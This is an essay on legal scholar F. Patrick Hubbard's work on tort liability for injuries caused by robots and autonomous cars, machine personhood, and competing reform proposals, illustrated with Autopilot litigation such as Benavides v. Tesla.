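# F. Patrick Hubbard on robot liability, regulation and the personhood of intelligent artifacts

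## Hubbard's work and the legal ideas behind it

F. Patrick Hubbard is an American legal scholar who has spent most of his career on torts, the part of the law that lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Late in his career he wrote a small group of works on who should pay when a robot hurts someone, and whether a machine could ever become something that nobody may own. He thinks ordinary American accident law can deal with robots more or less as it stands, and he proposes a test of a machine's capacities to settle whether it may be owned. Both positions rest on legal ideas much older than robots.

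### From defective products to robots

Hubbard joined the law faculty of the University of South Carolina in 1973. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2018), he had previously handled construction and products liability cases at a New York firm, then worked for a legal aid office in Austin, Texas. He and Robert Felix wrote *The South Carolina Law of Torts*, a treatise that had reached its fourth edition by 2011. He stopped teaching full time in 2015, and the Joseph F. Rice School of Law's page *F. Patrick Hubbard* now lists him as Ronald L. Motley Distinguished Professor Emeritus of Tort Litigation. A biography published by the University of South Carolina (2016) with one of his talks calls him a legal realist, roughly someone who studies law through what courts and officials actually do.

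Hubbard's writings on robots began with *Do Androids Dream?* (Hubbard, 2011), which dealt with ownership and set out a test for when a machine should count as a person. The article appeared in the *Temple Law Review*, but a draft was public by 18 December 2010, when a law blog's post, *Personhood and IT systems* (2010), drew attention to it. Hubbard then turned to liability in a paper given in April 2012 at the first We Robot, an annual conference on robots and the law. We Robot (2012) had announced the paper as "Regulation of Liability for Risks of Physical Injury From 'Sophisticated Robots'". Blackman (2012), in notes under the same title, recorded the response of the discussant, Samir Chopra, who worried about injuries from "emergent behavior" when several robots act together and about how to divide fault among the suppliers of a robot's parts.

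Hubbard developed that paper into his main work on liability, *Sophisticated Robots* (2015). The *Florida Law Review* published it in its 2014 volume but posted it online in May 2015, so people cite it under both years. A related chapter, "Allocating the Risk of Physical Injury from 'Sophisticated Robots'", is the second in Edward Elgar Publishing's *Robot Law*. The book is dated 2016, though Hubbard's own list of publications dates the chapter 2015.

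Hubbard formed his view of defective products in the 1970s, before he wrote about robots. In *Efficiency, Expectation, and Justice*, Hubbard (1977) examined what it means for a product to be "unreasonably dangerous". Courts then had two competing approaches. They could weigh the product's risks against its benefits, or they could consider whether it was as safe as people reasonably expected. In "Reasonable Human Expectations", a 1978 article in the *Mercer Law Review*, Hubbard favored the expectations approach.

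Neff (1980) summarises Hubbard's 1978 argument in a *Book Review* of a manual for manufacturers. Hubbard held that people's reasonable expectations should decide liability even where a product's benefits outweigh its risks. He admitted to a bias in favour of individual rights. He also objected that the competing test relied on vague terms such as "efficiency", "cost" and "benefit", and that nobody had settled how much each goal should weigh or who should do the weighing. He did accept efficiency as a tie-breaker when buyer and seller both had reasonable expectations or neither did.

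Judging products by people's expectations has real problems, and Neff lists several that critics had raised. A buyer who can see a danger expects it, so a maker might escape liability for an obviously dangerous machine that a cheap guard would have made safe. Bystanders may also have no expectations about a product that somebody else bought. This matters a good deal for robots, because a pedestrian hit by a driverless van has not bought the van. Hubbard wrote of "human" expectations where other writers spoke of "consumer" expectations, which at least leaves room to reply that a pedestrian can reasonably expect the vehicles on the road to have been put together properly.

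The expectations test had lost most of its support by the time Hubbard turned to robots. Following the products liability scholar David Owen, he reports that only a small and shrinking number of states still use it as the basic test of a design. Clune (2024) defends the test, arguing that the states that keep it have made it more rigorous, that jurors can apply it to complex designs, and that dropping it hurts the injured consumers whom products liability was meant to help.

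In the robot article, Hubbard treats efficiency as the dominant value and gives his 1978 argument a smaller role. He cites it to justify what he calls "pockets" of strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on anyone having been careless. It is hard to tell whether he had changed his mind or was just describing settled law, because the 1978 article was about what the law ought to be, while the later one mostly starts from existing law. Either way, when he wrote about robots he believed that American law already included some liability without fault, for a reason he had defended himself. That probably made him less inclined to think that robots needed a new kind.

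His work on "tort reform" pushed in the same direction. In *The Nature and Impact of the "Tort Reform" Movement*, Hubbard (2006) traced thirty years of efforts by frequent defendants to change tort law in their favour, at first in response to "crises" over liability insurance and from the 1980s through a more permanent movement. He concluded that the individual rule changes might matter less than the shift in rule-making from judges to legislatures, which brought politics and money into the process. After years of studying that history, he was unlikely to accept a new industry's case for special treatment without scrutiny.

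### What a plaintiff has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can ask a court for a remedy, usually money. Hubbard describes tort law as "corrective justice", in which whoever wrongfully injures another person must restore that person, as far as compensation can, to the position they would have been in without the wrong. Regulation differs in that it can apply even when nobody is hurt. Someone who drives twenty miles an hour over the limit and hits nobody can still get a speeding ticket, but has committed no tort because there is no injury to correct.

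The injured person, the plaintiff, has the burden of proving that the defendant owed a duty, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the harm is one for which courts give a remedy. A plaintiff who fails to prove any one of these points bears the loss. In a case about a product's design, the plaintiff generally also needs an expert to testify that a better design was possible.

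Tort law is mostly state law, so general statements about it are risky. Hubbard therefore works largely from the Restatements, which are summaries of the main areas of American law written by the American Law Institute, an independent body of about 4,000 lawyers, judges and professors. A Restatement is not a statute and courts can decline to follow it, but in practice judges rely on the Restatements heavily. The most important one for robots is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the Institute adopted in 1997. This approach is reasonable for Hubbard's purposes, because a company deciding whether to build a robot can't know in which state it will first injure someone, and so has to plan for roughly the general run of American law.

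Most claims for physical injury come down to negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Courts often express this by comparing the defendant with an imaginary "reasonable person". Hubbard also gives a version in terms of cost. Let AC stand for accident costs, the injuries that a person could foresee, and SC for safety costs, the price of feasible measures that would prevent them. Then:

If AC > SC, and the person runs the risk instead of paying for the safety measure, the person is negligent.

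If the safety measure would have cost more than the injuries, there is no negligence, even though somebody got hurt. A court should assess both costs as of the time of the decision, so it should not count a danger that nobody could have foreseen then or a safety device that did not yet exist. Hubbard concedes that "reasonably foreseen" and "reasonably feasible" are extremely vague terms, and a lot of litigation is about them.

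Ordinary negligence covers people who use, maintain or supervise machines. For companies that make and sell machines, the central idea is the defect, which the Restatement scheme Hubbard follows divides into three kinds.

- **Design.** The whole product line is less safe than it should have been, because the maker passed over a reasonable alternative design.
- **Warnings and instructions.** The maker failed to give reasonable information about a foreseeable danger that a significant number of users would not know about. A paring knife needs no label to explain that it is sharp.
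- **Manufacturing.** One particular item came out different from the maker's own specifications.

Design and warning claims use a cost comparison much like the one for negligence. Makers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse. Drunk driving is foreseeable, for example, so carmakers have to fit doors that stay shut in a collision if those doors are worth their cost.

### A harness and a missing bolt

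Hubbard gives a car without a shoulder harness as one example of a design defect. He gives no numbers, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose the harness costs $50 and the maker plans to build 100,000 cars. The safety cost is then $5 million. Suppose also that one in 5,000 of these cars will at some point have a crash in which the harness would have prevented a serious injury, and that such an injury costs $400,000 on average.

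SC = 100,000 × $50 = $5 million

AC = 100,000 × 1/5,000 × $400,000 = $8 million

The harness would prevent twenty injuries and costs less than those injuries would. A car without it therefore has a defective design, and the maker is liable to the people it injures. AC includes only the cost of the injuries that the harness would prevent, not the cost of every crash. The number of cars doesn't change the result, since the comparison for each car is $80 in injuries against $50 for the harness.

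If the risk is instead one in 10,000, the harness would prevent ten injuries worth $4 million. That is less than the $5 million it costs, so the design is not defective, and the ten injured people get nothing from the maker on this ground. The break-even point is one car in 8,000. Drawbacks of the harness can also change the result. If the risk is one in 5,000 but the harness itself causes $3.5 million worth of new neck injuries, its true cost is $8.5 million. That exceeds the $8 million worth of injuries it prevents, so the maker may leave it out.

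Hubbard acknowledges that when a precaution would cost more than the injuries it would prevent, innocent victims bear those injuries. He gives this unfairness as part of the reason the law makes exceptions.

The missing bolt is one of those exceptions. Suppose the maker does fit the harness, and the blueprint calls for four bolts to hold it. One car out of the 100,000 leaves the factory with three, and its driver suffers a $400,000 injury as a result. The factory had a sensible inspection routine. To catch that car, it would have had to inspect every car a second time at $20 each, spending $2 million to prevent a $400,000 injury. The maker did nothing wrong under the cost test, but it still has to pay for the injury.

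This is strict liability, which OpenCasebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* defines as liability in which the defendant must pay despite having neither acted intentionally nor failed to use reasonable care. Hubbard gives several reasons for accepting it here. The car is defective by the maker's own standard, which the rest of the line meets. The maker can spread the loss over its customers far more easily than one injured driver can absorb it. Consumers, and third parties harmed by the defect, are also entitled to expect a product that matches its specifications. This last reason repeats the 1978 argument, which Hubbard cites at this point in the robot article.

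Strict liability also applies to sellers who did not design the product. A dealer who sells the car without the harness is liable even though the dealer may have had no way of knowing that the design was bad. This is partly to make sure that the victim can find somebody with enough money to pay. A seller is also strictly liable for an injury that results from a false statement of an important fact about the product, even if the seller honestly believed it.

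### Persons and property

In every case so far, the car is property, a thing that persons own. Plaintiffs sue the driver, the dealer or the manufacturer, not the car. All three are persons in the legal sense, meaning they can hold rights and owe duties.

Legal personhood does not depend on intelligence. Hubbard compares a baby with a dog, which may well communicate better than the baby. The baby can own property, although an adult has to manage it. Nobody can sell the baby, and deliberately killing it is murder. The dog's owner can sell the dog or have it painlessly put down. Cruelty laws limit what the owner may do, but in Hubbard's account they do not make the dog a legal person. Even a "pet trust", a fund for looking after an animal after its owner dies, exists to carry out the owner's wishes.

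A legal person does not have to be human, either. Corporations have been legal persons for centuries. A corporation can own property and owe debts, and it has some constitutional rights, including free speech. In 1886 the US Supreme Court accepted, without hearing argument or giving reasons, that the Fourteenth Amendment protects corporations. Critics have complained about this ever since, but the Court has never overruled it.

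But a corporation is an odd sort of person, because it can think and act only through human beings and cannot vote. More importantly, it has owners, who can buy, sell or dissolve it with hardly any restriction, and the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, does not protect it. Hubbard explains this by treating corporate personhood as a convenient fiction, a way of arranging legal relations among human beings. When the fiction stops being useful to them, courts drop it and treat the corporation as a thing. He finds support in the opinions in *Citizens United*, the 2010 case on corporate political spending. By his count, at least seven of the nine justices believed that corporate rights exist only for the sake of the people behind the corporation.

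The corporation is only a limited precedent for machines. Hubbard's question about machine personhood is about self-ownership, the right not to be anyone's property, and a corporation does not have that right. A legislature could give a robot the same kind of personhood as a corporation, with a bank account and the capacity to be sued, and somebody would still own the robot.

In his article on robots, Hubbard considers whether the owner of a very capable robot should be liable for its acts as an employer is for an employee's. He doubts that the comparison works unless the robot has close to human capacities, which he thought unlikely in the near future. Courts would first have to decide whether anyone could own such a robot. If nobody could, Hubbard thinks the robot should be liable for its own torts, as a human employee is.

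## How existing law would handle injuries caused by robots

The robots Hubbard expected to see soon would be property, so anyone they injured would have to sue the people who made, sold, used or maintained them. In "Sophisticated Robots", Hubbard reviews how courts handled claims over earlier machines, then works out how they would handle a claim over a much more capable one.

### Safe robots and useful robots

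There is no agreed definition of a robot. Hubbard describes robots by five characteristics: size, mobility, connectivity (sending and receiving information), autonomy (responding to outside input by moving on their own) and intelligence (how fast they handle information and how far, if at all, they learn from experience). This description includes Roombas, cruise control and perhaps even programmable thermostats. Hubbard is mainly interested in "sophisticated robots", which would be large and mobile, and far more autonomous, intelligent and connected than the robots of 2014.

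Designers at the time mostly kept dangerous robots away from people, using barriers or sensors that stopped the machine when someone came near. Otherwise they kept a human in the loop, a person who supervised the machine and could take control, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Hubbard accepts that these measures made robots safe but thinks they greatly limited what robots could do, since a robot behind a barrier can't work alongside people and a supervised robot can't replace its supervisor. He compares robots to cars, which hardly anyone proposes to give up even though they kill people and pollute. He expected society to relax its limits on robots similarly and accept some extra injuries in return for the benefits.

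Someone who buys a robot can negotiate the contract and benefits from using the machine, while a passer-by may bear the risk of injury without either advantage.

### What a safety standard proves in court

Regulators and industry bodies write safety standards, and these standards often end up as evidence in lawsuits. Hubbard gives four rules for their effect, which come to this:

| Type of standard | If the defendant broke it | If the defendant met it |
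|---|---|---|
| Industry custom or private standard | Evidence against the defendant, but not conclusive | Evidence for the defendant, but not conclusive |
| Government standard | Generally makes the product defective | Evidence for the defendant, but not conclusive |

Industry custom can't be conclusive, because an industry might then set itself a low standard. Government standards are often only a minimum, so a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be careless. The exception is a standard that lawmakers meant to displace tort claims altogether. In practice, though, Hubbard thinks a plaintiff has a very hard time winning if the product meets the usual standards. Jurors assume that each side picked its experts to win, so they give a lot of weight to a standard from an outside body.

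In 2014 there were few such standards for automated cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, had published a scale in 2013:

- **Level 0:** the driver does everything.
- **Level 1:** the car automates one or more separate functions, such as stability control.
- **Level 2:** at least two main controls work together, such as adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic, and lane centering.
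- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must be available to take over with reasonable notice. NHTSA put Google's experimental car here.
- **Level 4:** the car handles the whole trip and expects no help, and may even be empty.

NHTSA regulated particular devices but attached no safety standard to any level of automation, which left much of the regulation to the states. Nevada passed the first law on autonomous vehicles in 2011, and its regulations required two people in any car under test, one of them able to take control. Hubbard points out that this kept a human in the loop even under rules that authorised "driverless" cars. He predicted that such limits would loosen, and Florida's did about two years later. Dahdah's *An Attempt To Control What Controls Itself* recounts that the Florida legislature removed its testing provisions in 2016, allowing autonomous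 cars to use public roads without any prior testing procedure.

### What happened when people sued

People have sued over automatic machines for a long time. Hubbard cites cases about lifts, escalators and a vending machine that served its soup too hot. Workers injured by industrial robots usually can't sue their employers, because workers' compensation pays them without proof of fault and takes away the right to sue in exchange. They sue the robot's manufacturer instead, and have mostly lost. Hubbard suggests this may be partly because it is easy to design for safety in a controlled place like a factory.

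Drivers have sued carmakers over cruise control, but the companies won both cases Hubbard cites. Meanwhile, carmakers kept adding automation. He concludes that lawsuits have done little harm to innovation in robotic cars.

Hubbard's most detailed example is the da Vinci system, which lets a surgeon operate small instruments from a console. Its maker, Intuitive Surgical, says it is not strictly a robot because it makes no decisions of its own. By late 2013 the company faced about fifty product liability suits. It had successfully defended several and settled at least one. One court held that the duty to instruct users might include a duty to train them, but Intuitive then won that case before a jury. Federal regulators were examining robotic surgery, and the head of the American obstetricians' professional body complained that the machine added about $2,000 to the cost of a hysterectomy with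 no demonstrable benefit. The company continued to do well. Hubbard thinks the system ought to work this way, with critics, regulators and plaintiffs all challenging a successful product that stays on the market.

This record shows that lawsuits didn't destroy these industries. It is much weaker evidence that lawsuits barely slowed them, because nobody can observe the robots that companies decided not to build. Hubbard notes that insurers have no claims history for a new kind of robot, so cover may be very expensive or hard to get. Ford can manage despite this, but a start-up may not be able to, and if it never launches a product, it won't appear in the law reports.

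Another problem with the factory cases is that manufacturers mostly won them, so they show little about how an industry copes when it loses. Hubbard attributes these wins to how easily factory robots can be fenced off, yet he also treats fencing as a serious loss of usefulness. If fear of liability was one reason for the fences, then liability did hold back more useful robots, and we would expect the lawsuits to fail. I don't know of any evidence in the article that settles whether it was.

 

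Comparing similar products before and after a change in liability law would be a better test. Hubbard had not made that comparison, but neither had the people he was answering, so the record he cites is a fair reply to claims that liability was doing serious damage. It can't show that the existing balance between safety and innovation is right.

### A claim against a car with a driver

Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control and lane centering hits a cyclist and injures her spine. The example is invented, but the steps follow Part III of the article. She can still sue the driver for carelessness. To win against the manufacturer, she has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed and would have prevented the crash. Hubbard thinks this requirement is too well established to change.

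The court would compare the safety of the two designs over all the cars' driving. If the car's system is as safe overall as the alternative the plaintiff proposes, Hubbard considers it irrelevant that the alternative, or a careful human driver, would have avoided hitting her. But the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing only that its cars are safer than cars without the system. It is still liable if a reasonable alternative would have prevented her injury, since otherwise it would have no incentive to improve a system that was already safer than having none.

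Her case is harder to prove if the car learned the behaviour that caused the crash. Engineers call such behaviour "emergent", meaning that nobody programmed it and the machine developed it as a way to reach a goal. The car may also have been exchanging data with other cars and with the road. Hubbard admits that the resulting problems of proof may be "virtually insurmountable". He says she needs an expert to testify that building the car to learn in this way failed the cost test, and that this failure caused her injury. If she can't find one, she loses, because the law has long placed the burden of proof on plaintiffs. He doubts that courts or legislatures would shift that burden to manufacturers, because doing so would expand their liability enormously.

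Samir Chopra had raised the same difficulties at the 2012 conference. Blackman's notes record him calling proof of defect and causation a "very difficult and tricky business", and mention that plaintiffs might ask legislatures to ease the burden. Every point in the notes also appears in the published article, so it is hard to tell which objections were Chopra's own and which he was summarising from Hubbard's draft. Hubbard's reply establishes who loses when proof fails but does not make the proof any easier. An awkward consequence is that a manufacturer could be safer from lawsuits if nobody can work out why its cars do what they do.

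Hubbard expects the car's own data to help. Cars already carried recorders that stored what happened just before a collision, and a robotic car would store more. That should make it easier to establish what the car did, though perhaps not why it had learned to do it. The cyclist usually wouldn't have to work out which supplier was to blame, because the seller of the finished car is liable for defects in the whole car. A component supplier is liable only if its part was defective or if it helped to integrate the part in a way that caused the defect.

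A plain programming error could count as either a manufacturing defect or a design defect. If it is a manufacturing defect, like the missing bolt, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. If it is a design defect, she has to satisfy the cost test. Hubbard prefers to treat it as a design defect, because a flowchart is less specific than a blueprint and because the same code goes into every car. He mentions Toyota's recall of 1.9 million vehicles over a programming error. But there is a case for calling it a manufacturing defect. If the specification requires the car to brake for cyclists and the code doesn't make it do so, the car has failed to meet the manufacturer's own standard, which was one of the reasons for strict liability in the case of the bolt.

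If a software error causes a crash, the manufacturer may well fix it with an update soon afterward. Hubbard tentatively suggests that a plaintiff who points to the update as a cheap alternative design should also have to show that a reasonable programmer could have removed the error before the sale. A modern car has something like 100 million lines of code, and an error is always easier to fix once somebody has found it.

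Connectivity may also help an injured person. Sellers already have to warn customers about dangers discovered after the sale if the warning is worth its cost, and a message to a connected car costs very little, though it takes some of the driver's attention. Manufacturers generally have no duty to recall a product unless the government orders it, but Hubbard thinks courts might come to require reasonable care in offering software updates.

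All this assumes that she can find a lawyer. American lawyers for injured people usually take a share of the winnings and get nothing if they lose, so on Hubbard's account it makes sense to take a case when:

cost of bringing the case < chance of winning × fee if it succeeds

Suppose, again with invented figures, that another cyclist breaks her wrist and has a claim worth $90,000, that her lawyer's fee is a third of what she recovers, and that the chance of winning is 40%. The expected fee is 0.4 × $30,000 = $12,000. A lawyer would take a case against a careless driver, which might cost $10,000 because jurors can usually judge driving without experts. A case against the manufacturer might cost $300,000, and at those odds it makes sense only if the claim is worth more than $2.25 million.

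As cars do more of the driving, more crashes will result from the car and fewer from the driver. Hubbard concedes that people with smaller injuries may then go uncompensated even when the car was defective. He is less worried about the effect on manufacturers. Their liability costs and car prices would rise, but owners would pay less for insurance.

### When nobody is driving

A Level 4 car has no driver to blame, but its user must still take reasonable care. According to Hubbard, this includes knowing when the system is malfunctioning and, to some extent, how to respond. This may be too much to expect of users. Florida's 2016 law let operators of autonomous cars watch television but required them to take control if the technology failed. Dahdah says it is almost impossible to notice a failure at high speed and steer to safety in a fraction of a second. If Dahdah is right, few users will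 be negligent, and most victims will be left with the expensive claim against the manufacturer.

Robots may also take over jobs such as guarding buildings. Some courts have held landlords liable for replacing human security with a lock and buzzer that protected tenants less well. Hubbard reads these cases as requiring human guards only if they cost less than the injuries they would prevent and a robot could not do the job as well. A robot therefore does not always have to match a human.

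Other writers had proposed stretching existing doctrines to make a robot's owner or user liable without fault. Besides doubting the comparison with employees, Hubbard finds the other analogies either unhelpful or premature:

- **Children.** Parents must supervise their children with reasonable care but are not generally liable for what their children do, so this comparison mostly leads back to negligence.
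- **Animals.** Owners are strictly liable for wild animals, for some trespassing animals, and for animals they know to be unusually dangerous. Nobody can say whether a robot is like any of these without knowing more about the robot.
- **Abnormally dangerous activities.** Strict liability applies to activities, such as blasting, that remain highly risky even with reasonable care and are not in common use. An experimental driverless car might qualify, but the argument weakens as such cars become common.

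He also warns that any of these expansions could reduce demand for robots, because buyers would count the extra liability as part of the price.

### Driverless cars and the Autopilot verdict

In 2014 Hubbard thought driverless cars would probably be on the market within a decade. He returned to robot injuries in his chapter for *Robot Law* and in a talk in April 2016. The talk's abstract, published by the University of South Carolina, repeats both the forecast and his conclusion that the legal system strikes an appropriate balance. The forecast was about right for taxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. The forecast was too optimistic for private cars, since in 2024 nobody could buy a car that would drive itself on any trip without supervision.

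The most prominent court test so far, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerns a car with a driver. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, as reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

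The case resembles one that Hubbard had described. Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with lane centering, the same combination he had used to explain why a system that improves safety overall can still be defective. The plaintiffs proposed three better designs: software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, cameras to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists these designs in its *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) and objects that they were not industry custom in 2019 and that the car met every standard that then applied. Under Hubbard's rules, those facts help Tesla but don't decide the case. The plaintiffs overcame the practical difficulty he had described without any new doctrine made for robots.

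The verdict supports Hubbard's view that existing law can handle such a claim, but gives less support to his view that it does so without discouraging innovation. Punitive damages make up more than 80% of what Tesla owes, and Hubbard excluded the rules on damages from the scope of his article. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls liability on this scale an "innovation tax" and predicts that manufacturers will abandon new safety features. Both this prediction and Hubbard's reassurance are hard to test, because nobody can observe the products that liability would keep off the market.

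The award may be overturned or reduced, because Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was pending as of 9 July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation argues in a brief, announced in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, given that the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million.

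Newer cases raise the question of what a car's data can prove. In June 2026 the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that had crashed into her home in Katy, Texas. The driver said the car was on Autopilot, as Stan reported in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes what appears to be the same crash and reports that federal investigators found the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. McGee had also been pressing the accelerator. Such a finding makes it much clearer what happened, but it doesn't settle whether a better design would have blocked the command.

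Hubbard expected most serious product cases to settle once a judge let them go to trial, because so much money is at stake and juries are hard to predict. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck, avoiding a trial over Elon Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026). Settlements pay victims sooner but leave other manufacturers with fewer rulings to guide their planning.

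## Hubbard's case against special liability rules for robots

In 2014 many American writers expected existing law to handle robots badly. Some thought injured people would go uncompensated, and others thought lawsuits would deter manufacturers. Hubbard answers both groups in the last part of "Sophisticated Robots". He objects that they assume a problem exists, with little or no argument, and that they either propose alternatives too sketchy to judge or give up on balancing safety against innovation.

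### Insurance that pays without fault

The cyclist with the broken wrist and the $90,000 claim could not find a lawyer to sue the carmaker. Under no-fault insurance she probably wouldn't need one. Once she showed that a car had injured her, an insurer (her own or the car owner's, depending on the state) would pay her medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, whether or not anyone had been careless. Motorists would fund the scheme through their premiums. Nidhi Kalra and colleagues suggested in 2009 that such schemes might become more attractive as cars did more of the driving, and Hubbard agrees that they might help people with small claims.

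He then lists the obstacles. States have traditionally regulated car insurance and would probably resist a national scheme. Plaintiffs' lawyers have an interest in keeping the fault system and would lobby against change. Manufacturers might object as well, because existing no-fault schemes generally still let injured people sue over defective products. The insurance might also cost more than liability insurance, since it would cover every accidental injury from a car.

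Most of these objections concern whether a no-fault scheme could pass, not whether it would be good. The objection about cost does concern its merits, but it includes only premiums. The extra injuries happen under either system, and without the insurance the injured people bear the cost. The right to sue manufacturers is also an advantage of these schemes, because it preserves much of the incentive to design safe cars. Hubbard does not reject no-fault insurance outright. If society wants to spread losses regardless of fault, he thinks no-fault insurance is a much better way to do it than rewriting liability law, because it needs no test of wrongdoing and is cheaper to run.

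Hubbard is harsher about compensation funds. In 2013 Kevin Funkhouser proposed one for autonomous cars, like the American fund for injuries from childhood vaccines. The companies distributing the cars would pay into the fund, injured people would claim from it, and the companies would be immune from tort suits. Hubbard asks whether the fund would pay when a human driver made the mistake or when the automated system was involved but worked properly, whether it would cover pain and suffering, and how it would fit with workers' compensation and social security. Nobody had answered these questions, so he concludes that the proposal is too incomplete to evaluate and should not be adopted yet.

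The effect on safety would depend on how the fund charged companies. With a flat charge per car, a company selling dangerous cars would pay the same per car as one selling safe cars, and would save nothing by preventing an accident. The fund could instead charge each company according to its accident record, but a new manufacturer would have no record on which to base the charge.

### Making the manufacturer pay regardless of fault

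Jeffrey Gurney, also writing in 2013, wanted manufacturers to be strictly liable for injuries caused by fully autonomous cars. He argued that claims under existing law need expert witnesses and so cost too much. Under his rule, someone hit by a driverless car would have to prove what the car did, but not that a better design existed. The manufacturer would pay and recover the money through the price of its cars.

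Hubbard replies that fault-based law has always left people without compensation when a lawsuit costs more than it is worth, and that Gurney needs to show why the costs would be too high in this case. This reply is weak because the problem's age doesn't make it less serious, and Hubbard himself expects it to affect more people as claims against manufacturers replace claims against drivers.

His better objection is that strict liability needs a test of which accidents count, because manufacturers who paid for every accident involving a driverless car would pay for many that human drivers cause. Hubbard thinks this could severely hinder innovation. American law has already tried a vague test. A section of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, adopted in 1964, made sellers strictly liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, without clearly defining the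 phrase. Over the following decades, courts mostly settled on comparing costs and benefits. Hubbard calls a return to open-ended liability "a giant step backward".

Strict liability would not necessarily change designs, though. The harness discussed earlier would cost $5 million across 100,000 cars and prevent $4 million worth of injuries. Existing law lets the maker leave it out and pay nothing. Under strict liability the maker would still leave it out, because paying $4 million for the injuries is cheaper than fitting it. Each buyer would pay about $40 more for the same car, and ten injured people would get compensation. With a new kind of robot the extra cost might be much larger and harder to insure, so Hubbard's worry about innovation is reasonable. But under existing law, the people who are hurt already bear most of that cost.

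### Immunity and Calo's open robots

Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor proposed in 2012 that manufacturers of autonomous vehicles be immune from suit. With total immunity, a court would dismiss the cyclist's claim even if she could prove that a cheap change to the software would have prevented her injury. She would have to rely on her own insurance or sue the car's user, if the user was careless. Manufacturers would still have to satisfy regulators and customers, but customers may care more about the people inside the car than about cyclists. A legislature could instead grant partial immunity by capping damages or allowing suits only for serious wrongs such as gross negligence.

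Hubbard doubts that immunity would help manufacturers much. If owners have to pay for injuries from defective robots, they will treat this as part of the price and buy fewer robots. If owners are immune too, victims bear the costs of defects while owners and sellers get the benefits. He also points out that where American law grants nearly total immunity, it generally regulates the activity for safety and gives victims some other source of compensation, whereas proposals for robots mostly offered neither. He expects opposition from competitors, from unions whose members robots might replace, and from consumer groups.

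These objections work well against Marchant and Lindor. They work less well against the narrower proposal in *Open Robotics*, where Calo (2011) was concerned with robots that people can modify and run other companies' software on, as they do with personal computers. He feared that a few big lawsuits would push manufacturers into selling closed robots that do only a few fixed things. He therefore wanted to protect makers of open robots from claims that arise from:

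- the use to which the owner puts the robot
- software from other companies that the owner chooses to run
- physical changes that the owner makes

If an owner's robot ran another company's "yard work" program and broke the neighbour's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the robot's maker. They could still sue if the maker's negligent design caused the damage. Calo rejected blanket immunity because it would remove an incentive to make robots safe. He did not think software companies necessarily needed protection, and suggested that the immunity might eventually expire. He also suggested encouraging or requiring owners to carry insurance, with more cover for a security robot patrolling a car park than for a small toy.

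Hubbard cites this proposal in a footnote and describes it correctly, but never discusses it separately. Two of Hubbard's main objections largely don't apply to it. Calo leaves makers liable for defective designs, so owners would not bear the cost of those defects, and his insurance scheme provides another source of compensation. Hubbard also warns that protecting a particular approach to robots puts its competitors at a disadvantage and could stifle the innovation it was meant to encourage. This objection does apply, because Calo's plan favours open robots over closed ones.

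Hubbard could have raised a more serious objection. Calo would presume against a lawsuit unless the plaintiff showed that the problem was clearly related to the robot's design, yet he also says it is extremely difficult to find out whether hardware or software caused a failure. The manufacturer would therefore win the doubtful cases, including some in which its design was at fault. Existing law already lets a manufacturer argue that someone's later changes caused the accident, without giving it a presumption in its favor.

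Calo supported his plan with earlier examples, notably the 1996 law known as Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Calo (2015) later explained in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* that Congress and the courts could protect the digital economy because only information was at stake, whereas robots can physically injure people. That makes Section 230 a weaker precedent for robots. His other main example, the 2005 law protecting gun makers from suits over criminal misuse, does involve physical injury. Congress has therefore been willing to grant this kind of immunity, though that does not show it was wise to do so.

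### Replacing lawsuits with federal standards

Marchant and Lindor also raised the possibility of preemption, in which federal safety standards displace state tort claims. If the manufacturer showed that a federal standard covered the feature the cyclist complained about, the court would dismiss her claim, and she or her insurer would bear the loss. The manufacturer would have a strong reason to meet the standard but little legal reason to exceed it, even if a further improvement cost almost nothing.

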